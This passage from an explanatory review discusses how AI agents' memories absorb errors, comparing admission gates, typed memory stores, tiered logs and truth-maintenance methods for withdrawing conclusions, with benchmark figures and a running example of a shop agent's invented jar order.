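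Some of the gate's mistakes on conversations are less serious than they look. It admitted the "false" fact that Melanie is into pottery, but pottery was one of her hobbies. In another case, the researchers had changed the date of a dance class, but the extracting model left the date out, so the admitted fact didn't contain the error. The true facts the gate rejected were often only implied by the speakers or spread over several turns.

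Asking the model for five scores instead of one adds very little. On the synthetic set, the false share was 6.9% with one score, 5.9% with five and 5.6% with ten, using a threshold that varied with the size of the store. The same model scores the same text each time, so it tends to repeat its errors, and averaging removes only random variation. The threshold mattered more, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 with five scores cut the false share from 6.9% to 1.2%.

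A real stream of candidate facts is unlikely to be half false, which changes how useful the gate is. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are false. At the rates for long conversations, the gate would block 35 false facts and 399 true ones. At the rates for shorter conversations, it would block 23 false facts and 70 true ones. Either way, the false share of saved facts drops from 5% to just under 3%, and the gate blocks between 3 and 11 true facts for each false one. That may be acceptable for account numbers, where a wrong entry is far worse than a missing one, but it seems excessive for a user's hobbies.

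### When the source is the agent's own guess

The gate, like Zhang and Li's contamination rate, measures whether a fact agrees with a text, not whether it is true. If that text is the agent's own draft order for 500 jars, the scores will be close to 1 and the invented figure will enter the store. The figure may then be more dangerous than it would be without a gate, because the shopkeeper knows that facts are checked before they are saved. Zhang and Li acknowledge that agreement is only a proxy for correctness, and warn that users may assume filtered memories have been verified.

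Their tests don't measure this risk. The conversations are between two people, so they contain no assistant that could have made something up.

The tests on conversations also differ from the method as described. The program compared each candidate with the agent's own memory, where the researchers had already put the true facts. This fairly tests whether a model notices contradictions, but it relies on the memory being right. If the shop's memory already listed the minimum as 500 and the supplier then wrote that it was 100, such a gate would score the correction as contradicted and reject it.

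One remedy would be to give the gate only text from outside the agent, such as the user's messages, documents and tool results. The invented 500 would then have no support. This would require a reliable record of what produced each passage, and the gate would also reject sound conclusions that the agent reached on its own. Zhang and Li didn't test this.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud computing division, already gives similar advice to companies that build agents. It recommends scoring each output against a reference text before it enters memory and, for high-stakes outputs, using a second model call to judge the output against the original context. It also recommends storing the results of these checks with each entry. The page gives no figures for how well these measures work, and both checks have the same limit as ConsistencyGate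 because they compare an output with whatever text the program supplies.

Amazon's page also warns against asking a model how certain it is of its own statements, because it will sound confident even about fabricated content. Asadolahi and colleagues similarly found that models often approve their own wrong answers. ConsistencyGate uses the same model to extract and check facts, but the model checks them by comparing a sentence with a text, which is easier than judging its own certainty.

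Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, come closer to what Amazon warns against. In their shared memory for several agents, a new entry passes the evidence check if the agent that wrote it gives it a confidence of at least 0.6, or if it comes from a highly trusted source. If an agent has mistaken its guess for a fact, the entry would easily pass on confidence. The paper describes the evidence check as the least resource-intensive of several defences, which also include blocking irreversible actions while an entry is still a draft.

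### Sorting entries by type

Ha and colleagues' system, MemGuard, tries to produce cleaner entries rather than reject bad ones. A model splits the conversation into small entries and labels each as a lasting fact, an event or a rule of behaviour. A second pass looks for anything the first one missed. The program stores the three types separately and compares a new entry only with others of its type, so an event can't overwrite a fact. Links connect related entries across types. When a question arrives, a model estimates which types are relevant, and the program uses that estimate to divide its search between them. In the ibuprofen example, the friend's good experience would stay an event rather than become general medical advice.

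On HaluMem, the benchmark for memory systems described earlier, MemGuard reached an accuracy of 89.5% for saved entries, compared with 61.9% for the best older system. But MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1 mini and was judged by GPT-4.1, while the older systems were run and judged with GPT-4o. When Ha and colleagues reran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its accuracy was 74.5%, so less than half of the improvement remained. Despite its more accurate entries, MemGuard gave wrong information in 16.3% of its answers, compared with 15.2% for MemOS.

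MemGuard has the same limit as the admission gate. Its second pass looks for omissions, not falsehoods, and everything it stores comes from the conversation. If the shop's agent had stated a minimum of 500, MemGuard would probably have stored the figure as a lasting fact. HaluMem's false-memory resistance score covers this problem, but MemGuard's main results don't include that score.

### Keeping the original record

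If a program keeps the original text, it can still recover a fact that a gate rejects or a summary omits. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a memory with two levels. The lower level holds the full log in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens each. The upper level holds short summaries, each linked to the pages it came from.

When a question arrives, the program retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router judges whether they are enough to answer it. If they are, the answering model uses only the summaries. Otherwise the program reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the log. In one test, the question was which books Joanna had recommended to Nate. The summaries mentioned a fantasy series but not its title, so the router sent the question to the log.

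Zhu and colleagues compared this with using only one level, on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo:

| Memory | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.755 | 260 | 1.2 |
| TierMem | 0.851 | 3,396, plus 584 for the router | 6.8 |
| Original log only | 0.873 | 7,398 | 17.2 |

They report that TierMem used 54.1% fewer input tokens than the log alone, though the saving is about 46% if the router's input tokens are counted too. On LongMemEval, accuracy was 0.752 with TierMem, 0.808 with the log alone and 0.678 with summaries. The links made a modest difference. Without them, the program had to search the whole log whenever the summaries weren't enough, and accuracy on LoCoMo was 0.836.

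This design is good at recovering details a summary left out, but much less suited to finding errors in a summary. The router checks whether the summaries are sufficient to answer the question. "Minimum order for jars: 500 units" fully answers a question about the minimum order, so the router would not open the log even if the number were wrong. The router also misses some of the gaps it is meant to catch. Among the questions answered incorrectly from summaries alone, it still relied on inadequate summaries for a quarter or a third, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses.

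A program could instead open the linked pages whenever an order or a payment depends on an entry. For the jars, the log of the first session would show that the figure first appeared in the agent's own draft and that no document mentioned it. But the agent has to look for a source that it didn't write itself. If it only searched the log for "minimum order", it would find the draft and might take it as confirmation.

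TierMem can also save what it finds in the log as new summaries. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions three times, average tokens per question fell from 3,958 to 2,419, and accuracy hardly changed (0.851 and 0.845). However, if the page TierMem read was the agent's mistaken draft, the new summary would link to that page and look better supported than the original note.

The original record also preserves the material an agent can use to work out a conclusion again. Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* found that the conclusion alone does not help an agent do this.

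### Withdrawing what rested on a false belief

Suppose the shopkeeper learns that the minimum is 100 and corrects the note. The restocking plan and the budget still assume 500. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Doyle presented a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief and uses these records to trace what follows from a change. In its simplest form, the program holds a belief $b$ if at least one of its recorded reasons consists entirely of beliefs that it also holds:

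$$\mathrm{held}(b) \iff \exists J \in \mathcal{J}(b) : \mathrm{held}(p) \text{ for every } p \in J$$

Here $\mathcal{J}(b)$ is the set of reasons recorded for $b$, and each reason $J$ is a set of beliefs.

When the shopkeeper retracts the minimum of 500, the program looks for every belief with a reason that depends on it. "Buy jars in lots of 500" has no other reason, so the program withdraws it, then withdraws the budget for surplus jars. If the conclusion that the storeroom needs another shelf has a second reason, such as a large delivery of lids, the program keeps it. Beliefs can't support one another in a circle, so the program wouldn't keep the figure just because the order log and the restocking plan cite each other. The program doesn't delete the beliefs it withdraws, and can restore them if the premise turns out to be right.

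An agent that doesn't record what its conclusions depend on can make mistakes far from the original error. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* tested agents that had stored verdicts on pieces of software without these dependencies. After something the verdicts depended on had failed, the agents published 55% of the affected items one step away from the failure and 71% of those at least three steps away.

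Doyle's method is hard to apply to free text because it needs a record of the reasons for each conclusion. In a classical system, the program makes each inference and can list exactly what it used. A language model may write a conclusion after reading thousands of words, and the conclusion doesn't show which of them it depended on.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to an agent's notes, so that withdrawing one note also withdraws those that depend on it. People supplied the links between notes for the tests, in which the method reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of MemTX and found that retracting an entry always deactivated everything recorded as derived from it, but they add that "a derivation never written down is never repaired". In *TRACE* (2026),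 a model proposes dependencies and a second step verifies them against the original observations, though this process may still miss some dependencies.

Chae and colleagues report the most encouraging result. In the supply-chain test described earlier, they asked a model which stored facts supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the model linked each fact to only about half of the conclusions that the fact had fed into, but these links led to between 95% and 100% of the conclusions that were wrong once the fact had been corrected. The same number of randomly chosen links led to about two-thirds of those wrong conclusions.

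Half the links can be enough because many facts don't affect the conclusion. Suppose the shop needs a shelf if either the jar order or the lid order is large, and only the jar order is large. A link to the jar order is enough, because the shop needs the shelf whatever the size of the lid order. If the jar order changes, the program follows the link and recalculates the answer from both facts. But these were yes-or-no questions with stated rules, and an agent's notes rarely state the rule behind a conclusion.

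Telling the model about a retraction in conversation is a poor substitute for recorded reasons. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models, which were told to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. The priority was then withdrawn. When the chosen candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When someone else had the highest score, accuracy was 93.1%. The models tended to drop a conclusion when one of its reasons was withdrawn, even if another reason still supported it. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised accuracy in the first case from 46.7% to 74.5%. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may well do better.

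A program can withdraw doubtful conclusions while it checks them. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything derived from a bad entry, then adds only the replacements that pass a check. The agent goes without some good entries during this process, but it can't act on a bad one.

AWS recommends a cruder method that needs no links. When a check detects a hallucination, the program flags for rechecking every entry the agent wrote in the current session and alerts the other agents. This works for errors that a check catches right away, but if the shop's error were found three weeks later, the program would flag entries from the wrong session. AWS also describes marking outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, so that people can trace an error.

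Correcting the memory may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 150 tasks and told the repair program which entries were faulty. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved fixed 34.0% of the tasks. Letting a model judge what to repair fixed 77.3%, and following recorded links to redo the affected steps fixed 85.3%. But when they ran the last request again with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the tasks fixed by following links failed again, compared with 12.1% of those fixed by the model. Redoing nearly every step cut this to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per task instead of about 6. None of these repairs can reverse an order that a supplier has already shipped.

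### What the checks cost

A gate adds work for every fact, even those the agent never uses again. ConsistencyGate took between 0.26 and 0.36 seconds per fact with five scores, and less than a tenth of a second with one. MemGuard took 17.8 seconds to write ten entries, while MemOS took 0.2 seconds. Reading the original log adds no work until the agent needs a fact, but then adds more work for each retrieval. A gate is therefore more efficient for facts that an agent uses every day, and the log is more efficient for the many that it never retrieves.

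Losing true facts at the gate is probably a bigger drawback than the extra computing. An agent that also keeps a log can recover those facts, and the log needs little storage, since a million tokens of English text take up only a few megabytes. However, a log that nobody can change also keeps things a user has asked the agent to forget.

Human attention is the hardest of these to supply. AWS advises reviewing detection logs regularly, and someone has to decide what to do with the flagged entries. If one of the 30 entries from a session is false, a person who rechecks them all spends most of the time on correct entries.

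It seems more sensible to ask a person to check an entry just before an expensive or irreversible action that depends on it than when the agent saves it, because most entries never lead to such an action. Where an independent source exists, a program can check the entry against that source first. In Kwon's access-control test, this prevented every wrong grant of access. For the jars, it means sending the supplier one email before the agent orders 500.
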